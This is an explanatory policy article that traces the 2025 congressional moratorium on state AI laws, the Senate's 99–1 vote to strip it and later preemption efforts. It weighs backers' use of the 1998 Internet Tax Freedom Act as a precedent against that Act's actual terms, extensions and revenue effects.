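# The Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

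## The 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws

In 2025 the United States Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for up to ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, policy analyst Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, and several industry groups cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as proof that such a pause had worked before. That law stopped states from placing new taxes on internet access. Opponents replied that a ban on one kind of tax is no model for a ban on safety and consumer regulation.

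Both measures are examples of preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme, so Congress can pass a law that bars states from regulating something. Congress usually replaces the state rules with federal ones, but sometimes it leaves no rules in their place. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services while the federal government cut back its own regulation of them. The 2025 moratorium went through several versions between May and July, none of which would have replaced the suspended state laws with a federal AI rule.

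### The state laws at stake

Congress had passed no general law on AI by 2025, and state legislatures were passing their own. In May the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* put the number of AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities at about 1,000. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, from July, counted nearly 100 state laws in force and nearly 1,000 more on the way. These counts reflect legislators' interest in AI more than the burden of regulation. Bullock expected most of the bills to fail, and thought the vast majority of those that passed would not meaningfully burden AI developers.

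Two measures from 2024 show the kind of AI law the more ambitious states wanted. Colorado's AI Act, signed that May, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that build or use these systems must take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A company that follows certain steps in the Act is presumed to have taken such care, according to a summary in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a June 2025 release from Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. The duties were then due to begin on February 1, 2026, but Colorado's legislature later postponed them.

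California's SB 1047 would have regulated the development of AI models rather than their use in decisions about people. It covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, to prevent harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Had he signed it, one state would have set terms for developers who sell to the whole country.

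Most of the other laws in dispute were more modest, and some were much older. The Senate Commerce Committee release listed a Utah law requiring certain businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities, and privacy laws in 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling. It also listed a 1981 Arkansas law against automated telemarketing calls. The list came from the moratorium's leading opponent in the Senate and relies on a broad reading of the proposal, which its wording may or may not support.

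### The House text

House Republicans put the moratorium into H.R. 1, the tax and budget package called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Section 43201 of the version the House passed gives the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) bars states and their political subdivisions, such as cities and counties, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that have entered interstate commerce. The ban would have lasted ten years from enactment. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws during that time, but states and localities could not have enforced those laws or existing ones until the ban ended.

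The reach of the ban depended on its definitions. The drafters defined "artificial intelligence" in the words of a 2020 federal statute, which the law firm DLA Piper quotes as "a machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The term "artificial intelligence system" covered hardware, data systems and other tools that rely on AI for even part of their operation, so a product with one AI component would have counted. The definition of an "automated decision system" was broader still. It covered any process that uses AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis to reduce a question to a simple result, such as a score or a recommendation, which then replaces a person's decision or materially influences it. Under that definition, an ordinary statistical model that produces credit scores would qualify even if it used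 no machine learning.

The exceptions came in two branches. Under the first, a state could go on enforcing a law that met all of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help its deployment or operation, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that speeds its adoption.
- It places no substantive requirement on AI as to design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fees or anything else, unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
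- It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and cost-based and falls equally on comparable systems that do not use AI.

The second branch was shorter. It saved any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

The House text did not clearly spare generally applicable laws, which cover conduct whatever technology is used, such as a ban on fraud, though many readers thought it did. The exception's three conditions were joined by "and", so a law had to meet all of them. A state's consumer protection statute would have failed the first, because its primary purpose is not to promote AI, even if it treated AI the same as everything else. Without relying on the exception, a state could still have argued that the ban never covered the statute, because a general law against deception does not "regulate" AI merely by applying to a company that uses it. That argument may well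 have won. Bullock, who notes that the exact scope of the House version was in dispute, reads the moratorium as leaving generally applicable laws alone. But the courts would have had to settle the question.

Under the exception for criminal laws, a state that made deceptive election deepfakes a crime could have kept enforcing its law, while Arizona, which imposes a civil penalty for them, could not have.

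The House text names seven kinds of requirement, including taxes. It would let a state tax an AI system if the state taxed comparable software in the same way. This resembles the 1998 Act's bar on discriminatory taxes, which are broadly taxes that treat an online sale worse than the same sale made by other means. The other six kinds of requirement, from design standards to civil liability, are mostly outside tax law.

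IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that the House added two of these provisions, the reference to interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties, shortly before the vote. The House passed the package on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214.

### The Senate versions and the 99–1 vote

H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which excludes provisions "extraneous" to the federal budget, as Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* explained. The House version of the moratorium was easy to challenge under this rule because its only tie to the budget was the money for federal computer systems in the same section, which the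 Commerce Department could have spent just as well without the moratorium.

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the proposal as a condition on federal funding. His committee's June 5 text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for state broadband projects. To remain eligible for the new money, a state had to comply with what the text now called a "temporary pause" on its AI laws. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found this version compatible with the Byrd Rule.

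Cruz's version turned the House's command to the states into a condition on a grant, so a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. How freely states could refuse was disputed. In Cantwell's reading, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money, which would have put its whole BEAD allocation at risk, not just a share of $500 million.

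Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, argued that Cruz's text would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians and others against AI imitations of their voices.

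In the last days of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and rewrote the exception for generally applicable laws. The new version gave as examples the common law and laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Under a new test, however, even these laws were exempt only so far as they could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably serving their broader purpose.

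Critics thought the undue-burden test would remove the protection that the list of examples gave. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations, which pointed out that many recent child safety laws respond to problems that algorithms created, and so burden AI systems by design. It also quotes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which warned that even the ELVIS Act might be suspended. Both objections follow from the amendment's wording. Cantwell's claim that states and parents would have to prove the absence of an undue burden is weaker, because the passage quoted in her release does not assign the burden of proof. Even so, a company facing a state lawsuit could have raised a new federal defense and argued over a vague standard.

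The deal lasted about two days. Blackburn abandoned it during the "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before a reconciliation bill passes, and joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. It then passed the bill 51–50, and President Trump signed it on July 4.

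The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* notes that Cruz voted to strike the provision after championing it for weeks. Once the compromise had failed, senators had little to gain from defending the moratorium, so the count does not show which of them had been ready to accept some form of pause. The vote does establish that the moratorium, as then written, lacked a majority even under a procedure that required no Democratic support.

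### What followed

Republican leaders returned to the idea within months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on November 19 that lawmakers were circulating preemption language for the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. This route required more Senate votes than reconciliation. Bullock calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and concluded that any future moratorium would need to include some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance. The final defense bill left preemption out.

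Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI regulation on December 11, 2025. The order would hit California hardest, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), because California had enacted the most AI regulations of any state since 2016. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. This one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some BEAD money from states with laws it considered onerous. Cruz's June text had also used BEAD money to put pressure on states.

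In 2026 bills in Congress began to pair preemption with federal rules, much as Bullock had predicted. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They narrowed it after criticism and in July introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of the most advanced AI models, including independent evaluation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the Act's preemption as limited to the functions it covers, so states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A later release from Trahan's office adds that states would keep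 their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees on July 23. Senate negotiators had their own draft by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the chance of action before the November midterms had essentially gone. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no general preemption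 of state AI laws.

States have meanwhile continued to regulate AI. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

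## What the Internet Tax Freedom Act did

The 1998 Act began as a dispute over sales tax. Forty-five states taxed retail sales in the 1990s. About 12 of them had started to apply that tax to monthly internet access fees, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). Their legislatures had not voted on the matter. Noto (1998) explained in *Internet Tax Bills in the 105th Congress* that revenue departments had applied existing taxes to access through their own rulings.

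Such rulings could ruin a business. James Walton, who ran an internet provider in Tennessee, told the committee that the state's revenue department had informed him in writing in 1994 and 1996 that he did not have to collect sales tax. After an audit in 1996, the department told him he should have been collecting it since January 1993. His business failed and he filed for bankruptcy.

Another worry was that more than one state might claim the tax on a sale across state lines. In the committee's example, a company in State A keeps its server in State B and takes an order from a customer in State C, who has the product delivered to State D. Supporters of the bill often said that the country had 30,000 state and local taxing jurisdictions, a figure President Clinton repeated in his *Statement on Senate Action on Internet Tax Freedom Legislation* (1998).

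That number overstates the danger. Only about 6,600 jurisdictions imposed sales and use taxes, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). In an estimate included in that report, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) could not identify any existing tax that clearly met the bill's definition of "multiple or discriminatory". States were already taxing internet access, but special taxes on online sales were still only feared.

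### The sponsors and the states

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, introduced the legislation in March 1997 (Congressional Digest, *Recent Action on Internet Taxation*, 2000). Wyden's first version had no end date and did not protect taxes that states were already collecting.

State and local officials objected that Congress was taking away revenue and their authority to set tax policy. Tim Kaine, then a Richmond city councilman and now a senator, testified for the National League of Cities. He thought an indefinite ban was unnecessary because so few states and localities taxed the internet, and he feared that local taxes would fall harder on Main Street shops than on their online competitors. Governors were divided. The governors of California, Texas, New York and Virginia supported the bill, while the policy statement *Internet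 Taxation* set out the governors' alternative, which combined a ban on further taxes on internet access with a simpler, more uniform state sales tax.

The Senate argued largely about how long the ban should last. The Commerce Committee had approved about six years, the Finance Committee two and the House three. On October 7, 1998, Wyden and John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked for four years. They argued that some state legislatures did not meet every year and would need time to act on the results of a planned study. The Senate rejected the change by 52 votes to 45 and kept the term at three years. During the debate, Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, guaranteed that senators would ask for an extension when the ban ran out, perhaps a permanent one.

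The Senate passed the bill 96 to 2 the next day. Congress then added it to a roughly 4,000-page spending bill, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Bill Prevents Internet Taxes* (1999). Clinton signed the spending bill on October 21.

### The ban and its limits

The ban itself takes up only a few lines. The Congressional Record's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) gives the wording the Senate adopted, under which no state or locality could impose two sorts of tax:

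- taxes on internet access;
- "multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce".

The ban ran from October 1, 1998, until three years after enactment. Some later accounts wrongly give the first term as ten years.

Under the Act, a tax on online sales is discriminatory if the state does not generally impose it at the same rate on similar offline sales, or if it makes a different person responsible for collecting or paying it. A multiple tax occurs when two states, or localities in different states, tax the same online transaction without giving credit for the other's tax. A state and one of its own cities may still both tax an online sale, as they do sales in shops.

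The 1998 Act barred states from taxing internet access, unless they already did, and from taxing online purchases at a higher rate than the same purchases in shops. For example, a state with a 6% sales tax and no existing tax on internet access could not add $1.20 in tax to a customer's $20 monthly internet fee. If the customer bought a $25 book online, the state could charge the same 6% tax that applied in shops, or $1.50. It could not charge 8%, or $2.00, on the online purchase while charging 6% in shops.

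In practice the customer often paid no tax on the book because of a separate rule. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court had held that a state could not make a seller collect its tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. The buyer still owed a "use tax", but hardly anyone paid it. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas told colleagues that his state collected nothing from its tax on mail-order purchases.

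Opponents criticized the bill over this gap. In an exchange in the Congressional Record, Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat, asked Wyden whether Florida could require Amazon.com to collect tax on a book ordered from Seattle. Wyden replied that the bill treated the internet no differently from anything else, and Graham concluded that the answer was no. Online sellers did have an advantage over local shops, but it came from *Quill* and would have remained if the bill had failed. *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, calls the moratorium and sales tax collection by remote sellers "largely unrelated".

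The Act overlapped with the Supreme Court's *Quill* decision in one provision, which barred states from making a distant seller collect tax merely because residents could reach its website on an out-of-state server. Some retailers relied on this provision to set up online subsidiaries that they claimed did not have to collect sales tax. The Court overruled *Quill* in 2018, and states can now require many distant sellers to collect sales tax, even though the 1998 Act is still in force.

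The grandfather clause let states keep access taxes that they had "generally imposed and actually enforced" before October 1, 1998. A statute had to authorize the tax, and either the state must have generally collected it or its tax agency must have publicly announced that it applied to internet access. A private letter or a surprise audit of the kind Walton described would not have been enough. The House Judiciary Committee had proposed a narrower clause that covered eight named states and would have required each to confirm its tax with a new law within a year. The list left out Texas, which generated half the revenue at stake by CBO's estimate (House Judiciary Committee, *Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998*, 1998).

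Another clause preserved all other valid state and local tax laws. Internet companies still owed income and property taxes, and the Act did not count a fee for a specific service as a tax.

The ban covered only taxes, so states remained free to regulate internet businesses in other ways. Congress made this explicit in 2004 by adding a clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, which provides that the Act does not affect any federal or state regulatory proceeding "not related to taxation".

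### Child protection and children's privacy

Some companies had to protect children to benefit from the ban. A business that knowingly put material harmful to minors on the web for profit lost its protection unless it restricted access by people under 17. It could do so by requiring a credit card or an adult access code, accepting a digital certificate that verified age, or using other reasonable and feasible measures. Internet access providers had to offer each new customer screening software that could block such material, free or for a fee. This duty applied to contracts made six months or more after the Act became law.

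A company that didn't meet these conditions lost its protection from the taxes in question, but neither condition made it illegal to operate without age checks or screening software. In the example above, the state could have charged its $1.20 tax on a $20 access plan if the provider had not offered the software.

The same spending law also contained separate federal privacy rules, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had surveyed 212 commercial children's websites in March 1998 and found that 89% collected personal information from children, while only 1% required a parent's consent to collect or disclose it. The agency asked Congress to legislate.

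The resulting law covers commercial sites and online services that are directed at children under 13, or whose operators know they are collecting a child's information. It required the FTC to write rules within a year. The rules would require operators to post notice of what they collect, get verifiable consent from a parent, let parents see the information and stop its further use, and keep it secure. Operators could not require a child to give more information than necessary to play a game or enter for a prize.

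This privacy law also limits the states. According to the U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection* (2022), states may not impose liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal treatment of the activities it covers, which still allows state laws that are consistent with the federal rules. State attorneys general may also enforce the federal rules by suing in federal court on behalf of their residents, though they must normally notify the FTC first. In the same law, Congress suspended some state taxes without replacing them and set a federal standard for children's privacy that states could help enforce.

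### The study commission

The sponsors presented the three-year ban as time to work out a lasting policy. The Act therefore created the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce, with three federal members, eight from state and local government, and eight representing business and consumers. The commission had 18 months to study how governments taxed internet transactions and comparable sales, and to report to Congress. Any recommendation needed the support of two-thirds of the members, or 13 of the 19.

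Governor James Gilmore of Virginia, who had written to McCain in September 1998 to urge the Act's passage, chaired the commission. When the commission reported in April 2000, no plan on the main tax questions had won the required majority. A smaller majority still sent Congress proposals to make the ban on access taxes permanent and extend the ban on multiple and discriminatory taxes for five years. The members could not agree on how states should tax sales by distant sellers, the issue that mattered most to state governments.

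### From three years to permanent

Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent. It let the ban lapse before two of those extensions, for about five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months beginning in November 2003.

| Year of enactment | Ban extended to | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 21, 2001 | Original Act |
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Covered DSL (high-speed access over telephone lines); excluded internet telephone calls |
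| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Ended grandfather protection for states that had dropped their access taxes |
| 2014 (two laws) | December 11, 2014, then October 1, 2015 | None |
| 2015 (three laws) | December 11, 2015, then December 22, 2015, then October 1, 2016 | None |
| 2016 | Permanent | Set June 30, 2020, as the end of the grandfather clause |

The ban lapsed a second time because of a disagreement over its length and scope. In September 2003 the House voted to make it permanent, extend it to the telecommunications used to provide access, and abolish the grandfather clause. *Governors Oppose Permanent Internet Access Tax Exemption* (Mark, 2003) reported that the National Governors Association was willing to extend the existing ban but warned against broadening it. Some states had begun taxing DSL, arguing that it was a telephone service and so outside the Act. Congress settled on a four-year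 extension that brought DSL under the ban but gave states two years to phase out existing taxes on it. Both periods were backdated to November 2003.

An expiry date gave Congress a reason to review the law as technology changed. *Internet Taxation* (Maguire and Noto, 2005) listed this as an advantage of temporary extensions, but noted that a permanent ban would give companies and customers more certainty. By 2014 and 2015, Congress was routinely attaching extensions to spending bills without amending the Act, and one extension lasted only 11 days. In February 2016 a trade law made the ban permanent, as Dorgan had predicted.

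The grandfather clause lasted almost 19 years beyond the original three-year term. It initially covered 13 states, by the Congressional Research Service's count, but several gave up their access taxes voluntarily. Seven were still collecting them in 2016: Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin. The clause expired on June 30, 2020.

### What the ban cost the states

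States and localities collected little from taxing internet access at first. CBO estimated in January 1998 that they had collected close to $50 million the previous year, but by July it had found that this figure included unpaid bills that companies were disputing, and that actual collections were significantly lower. The grandfather clause then let states keep most of this revenue, so the Act's early cost was mainly the lost revenue from taxes that other states might have introduced later.

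That cost grew as more people went online and paid more for faster connections. In 2003 CBO estimated that ending the grandfather clause would cost $80 million to $120 million a year, according to Maguire and Noto. A ban on taxing DSL would cost another $40 million in 2003, rising to $80 million a year by 2008.

By 2016 the seven states still taxing internet access were collecting a combined $563 million a year from it, according to a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service. That is the best available guide to what they gave up in 2020, because it measures taxes people actually paid. The agency also cites an estimate that the ban could reduce potential state and local revenue by as much as $6.5 billion a year nationwide. That estimate assumes every state and locality would apply its sales tax to internet access, which is unlikely, since several states dropped such taxes that they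 could have kept.

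## How backers of the moratorium used the 1998 Act

Thierer (2024) proposed a pause on AI regulation about a year before the House voted for one, and cited the 1998 Act as one of his models. He published the idea on May 29, 2024, and submitted it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the following week. Cruz was already making a looser comparison between AI and the early internet. By June 2025, Cruz, a technology trade group and anti-tax campaigners were all citing the Act or the internet policy it was part of.

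### Thierer's learning period

Thierer counted more than 700 AI proposals before Congress and state legislatures, and argued for a "learning period moratorium". He said it would leave room for new kinds of AI to develop, which he thought mattered most for small companies and open-source developers. It would also give lawmakers and experts time to find out which problems needed regulation before they wrote rules.

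Thierer admitted that Congress's earlier attempts to restrain regulators had mixed results. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to refrain from regulating in certain cases, but he complained that the agency mostly ignored this requirement. He thought moratoria had worked better, citing the 1998 Act and a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight.

Thierer's proposal would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state and local rules that interfered with a national market. It covered new federal rules as well as state ones, but left states some of their traditional authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. The House text would have bound only the states, with no exception for those subjects, and would have stopped them from enforcing laws they had already passed.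 It also lacked the review Thierer wanted Congress to require, in which every federal agency would use the pause to learn how existing rules applied to AI.

In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the journalist Lichfield (2025) called the House version much broader than Thierer's, which Lichfield read as covering only rules on AI developers. Most state AI laws govern how people use AI. Lichfield's examples included bans on campaign deepfakes in New Hampshire and Alabama, and an Illinois law that stops employers from using AI hiring tools to infer an applicant's race from a zip code. He compared such laws to speed limits, not to rules on what cars Ford may build.

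Lichfield is right about the difference in breadth, but he describes the original proposal as more clearly limited than it was. A ban on state rules that interfere with a national market could also cover rules on the use of AI. Within a year, Thierer named Colorado's AI Act as a target, and that law covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. He did not write the House language, according to a press report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, but he praised it as ambitious.

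In September 2024 James Erwin of the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform argued in The Washington Times (2024) that Congress should override state AI bills as it had overridden internet taxes. California's SB 1047 was then on Governor Newsom's desk. Erwin used the Act as an example of a legal technique in which Congress claims the sole right to regulate something and then chooses not to. He correctly gave the ban's first term as three years, but wrongly said that it also bound federal agencies.

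Legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, against 743 in all of 2024, according to *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), comments submitted in April to a House working group on data privacy. Thierer would have preferred Congress to override state barriers outright, but he doubted that members could agree on a national policy. He proposed a temporary pause on new AI-specific rules instead, because it did not require that agreement. He wrote that the moratorium should at a minimum cover state frontier-model laws such as SB 1047, and that Congress should also consider including laws on algorithmic discrimination.

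In the same comments, Thierer described the 1998 Act as an earlier learning period, in which Congress encouraged a market while it studied what policy was needed. That fairly describes the plan in 1998, but the study commission could not agree on the main tax questions, and Congress kept renewing the ban anyway. The Act is therefore a better precedent for his argument that a moratorium leaves room to innovate than for his argument that it gives Congress time to learn.

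The Energy and Commerce Committee had already approved the moratorium when Thierer testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He told members that an AI moratorium would work "in a similar fashion" to the 1998 Act and urged them to implement the committee's version. He now described the moratorium as a limit on state and local rules and no longer argued for a pause on new federal ones.

### Cruz's hearing and the ten-year figure

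Cruz chaired a hearing on AI on May 8, 2025, a few days before the moratorium appeared in the House bill. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, records his opening argument that Washington had chosen a "light touch" for the internet in the 1990s and should do the same for AI. He cited the Telecommunications Act, Clinton's trade agreements and a "10-year Internet tax moratorium" passed in 1998 to keep state laws from stifling online commerce. By 2000, he said, productivity gains and investment growth had hit historic highs for five straight years.

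The first term was three years, and Clinton called the law a "3-year moratorium" in remarks from the White House (1998). The error made the precedent look like a closer match than it was, since the longest extension before 2016 was seven years.

Cruz brought up ten years again at the end of the hearing, when he asked the four witnesses, all technology executives, whether they would support a "10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or "some form of Federal preemption". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that a single federal approach with a light touch sounded great. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD asked for an aligned federal approach with thoughtful regulation, and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave agreed with both.

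Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said yes. He cited Cruz's example that "this worked for the internet" and added that many details were still unsettled. He wanted the federal government to be able to lead, especially on product safety and pre-release reviews.

Cruz had combined two options in one question, so the answers do not show that any of the four wanted a pause without federal rules. Smith named two areas where he expected the federal government to take the lead, but the House text had no federal rules on either.

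Smith credited the internet analogy to an op-ed that Cruz had published the year before with "Senator Graham". The name is a transcript error for Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) gives the op-ed's title as "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". Cruz and Gramm argued that a "hands-off approach" to the early internet had led to extraordinary growth. Thierer's May 2024 proposal links to the op-ed, so the general analogy was in print before he suggested a moratorium.

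### The internet policy of the 1990s

The light touch that Cruz praised was a collection of measures, which restrained different parts of government.

| Measure | What it did | Whom it restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Act of 1996: market entry | Barred state and local rules that prevent a company from offering telecommunications services | States and localities |
| Telecommunications Act: forbearance | Required regulators to hold back in certain cases, to encourage competition | The FCC and state regulators |
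| Telecommunications Act: Section 230 | Shielded online platforms from liability for much of what their users post | Mostly states and private plaintiffs; federal criminal law still applied |
| 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce and presidential directive | Told agencies to avoid new and unnecessary regulations, taxes and tariffs on online commerce | Federal agencies |
| 1998 Act | Barred new taxes on internet access, and multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce | States and localities |

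The 1997 framework set out the philosophy most fully. Eighteen federal agencies produced it under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to Clinton, who described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (1997). The framework also asked state and local governments to work out a simple, uniform approach to taxing online sales, but it could not compel them. In an accompanying directive, Clinton said that "the private sector must lead" and told the federal government to encourage industry to regulate itself, but he conceded that in some areas "government involvement may prove necessary" (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

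The 2025 moratorium would have done the opposite, restraining the states while leaving federal agencies free to regulate. Of the measures in the table, only the 1998 Act restrained the states for a fixed period. Cruz credited the growth of the 1990s to all the measures together, so he gave little evidence about the effect of a temporary restraint on the states, the one device the moratorium copied.

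The federal government also intervened at times. Kraus points to the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which added some rules while relaxing others, and the children's privacy law that Congress passed alongside the 1998 Act.

### From a pause to growth

The backers' argument comes down to four steps:

1. AI, like the internet, is a general-purpose technology that could change almost every part of the economy.
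2. States will burden it with conflicting rules, which small companies are least able to follow.
3. Congress can suspend those rules for a time without first agreeing on its own.
4. The technology will then grow quickly, as the internet did.

AI's broad usefulness makes a pause attractive but also hard to design. An internet access tax is a single charge on a monthly bill, whereas Thierer acknowledged in 2024 that AI preemption would be challenging because AI touches almost every field, including many that states have long governed.

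To argue that state laws would create conflicting rules, the backers could cite Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. When he signed his state's AI Act, he warned that a patchwork of such laws would hold back innovation and deter competition. He asked Congress for a national approach and later endorsed a federal moratorium.

Cruz also cited Europe. He told the May hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that America's is now more than 50% larger because of technology and shale energy. He blamed heavy European regulation for the difference. Kraus replies that most of the major EU technology laws arrived long after American companies had become dominant, so they cannot fully explain the gap. He thinks Cruz has a stronger point where the EU has no common policy, because a growing company then faces 27 sets of national rules. That is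 a good argument for uniform rules, but a moratorium without a federal standard would create uniformity only by leaving no rules in place.

The claim about growth is the weakest part of the case, partly because of its dates. The claim covers five straight years, 1996 to 2000, and more than half of that period had passed when the 1998 Act's ban began on October 1, 1998. The Telecommunications Act fits the dates better, and Cruz did credit several decisions together, but timing alone would not show that any of them caused the boom.

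The ban also changed little when it began, because of the grandfather clause. A typical customer's bill would have been the same in November 1998 as in September. A promise of no new taxes may still have encouraged investors, but Cruz offered no evidence that it did.

### CCIA's estimate

Backers kept up the comparison as the Senate took up the moratorium. Cruz told National Review that it followed "a proven model", and Americans for Tax Reform urged Congress to preempt AI regulation as it had preempted internet taxes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, supplied numbers. CCIA's *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), which appeared on June 25, six days before the Senate vote, estimates what the country would have lost in 2014 if states had been taxing internet access:

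1. State taxes that raised the price of broadband by 2.5% would have cost about 5 million connections, according to a 2014 study by the Phoenix Center, a think tank.
2. That was about 1.2% of fixed connections and 1.7% of mobile ones, using the FCC's counts.
3. Three published studies of how internet connections affect economic output put the loss at about $48 billion of GDP.
4. Extra GDP yields federal tax receipts at a rate of about 17%, so the federal government would have lost 0.17 × $48 billion, or about $8 billion.

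The arithmetic is right, and 2.5% is a modest tax. A 6% state sales tax on internet access would have raised prices by more. But CCIA deducts nothing for the seven states that were still taxing access, where the ban had not lowered prices, or for states that would have chosen not to tax it.

The step from connections to GDP is more doubtful. A loss of $48 billion across 5 million connections is $9,600 of output a year for each one. A 2.5% tax adds $1 to a $40 monthly plan. People who would cancel over a dollar a month probably get less out of the service than most customers do, and some would still have another connection, since the total counts fixed and mobile service separately. A figure based on the value of connections in general therefore probably overstates the loss.

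Even if every step of the estimate is correct, the Act accounts for only a small part of the internet's growth. CCIA also presents the spread of high-speed access, from almost no households in 1998 to more than 90% today, as growth that followed the Act. By its own figures, more than 98% of the connections in 2014 would have existed without the ban.

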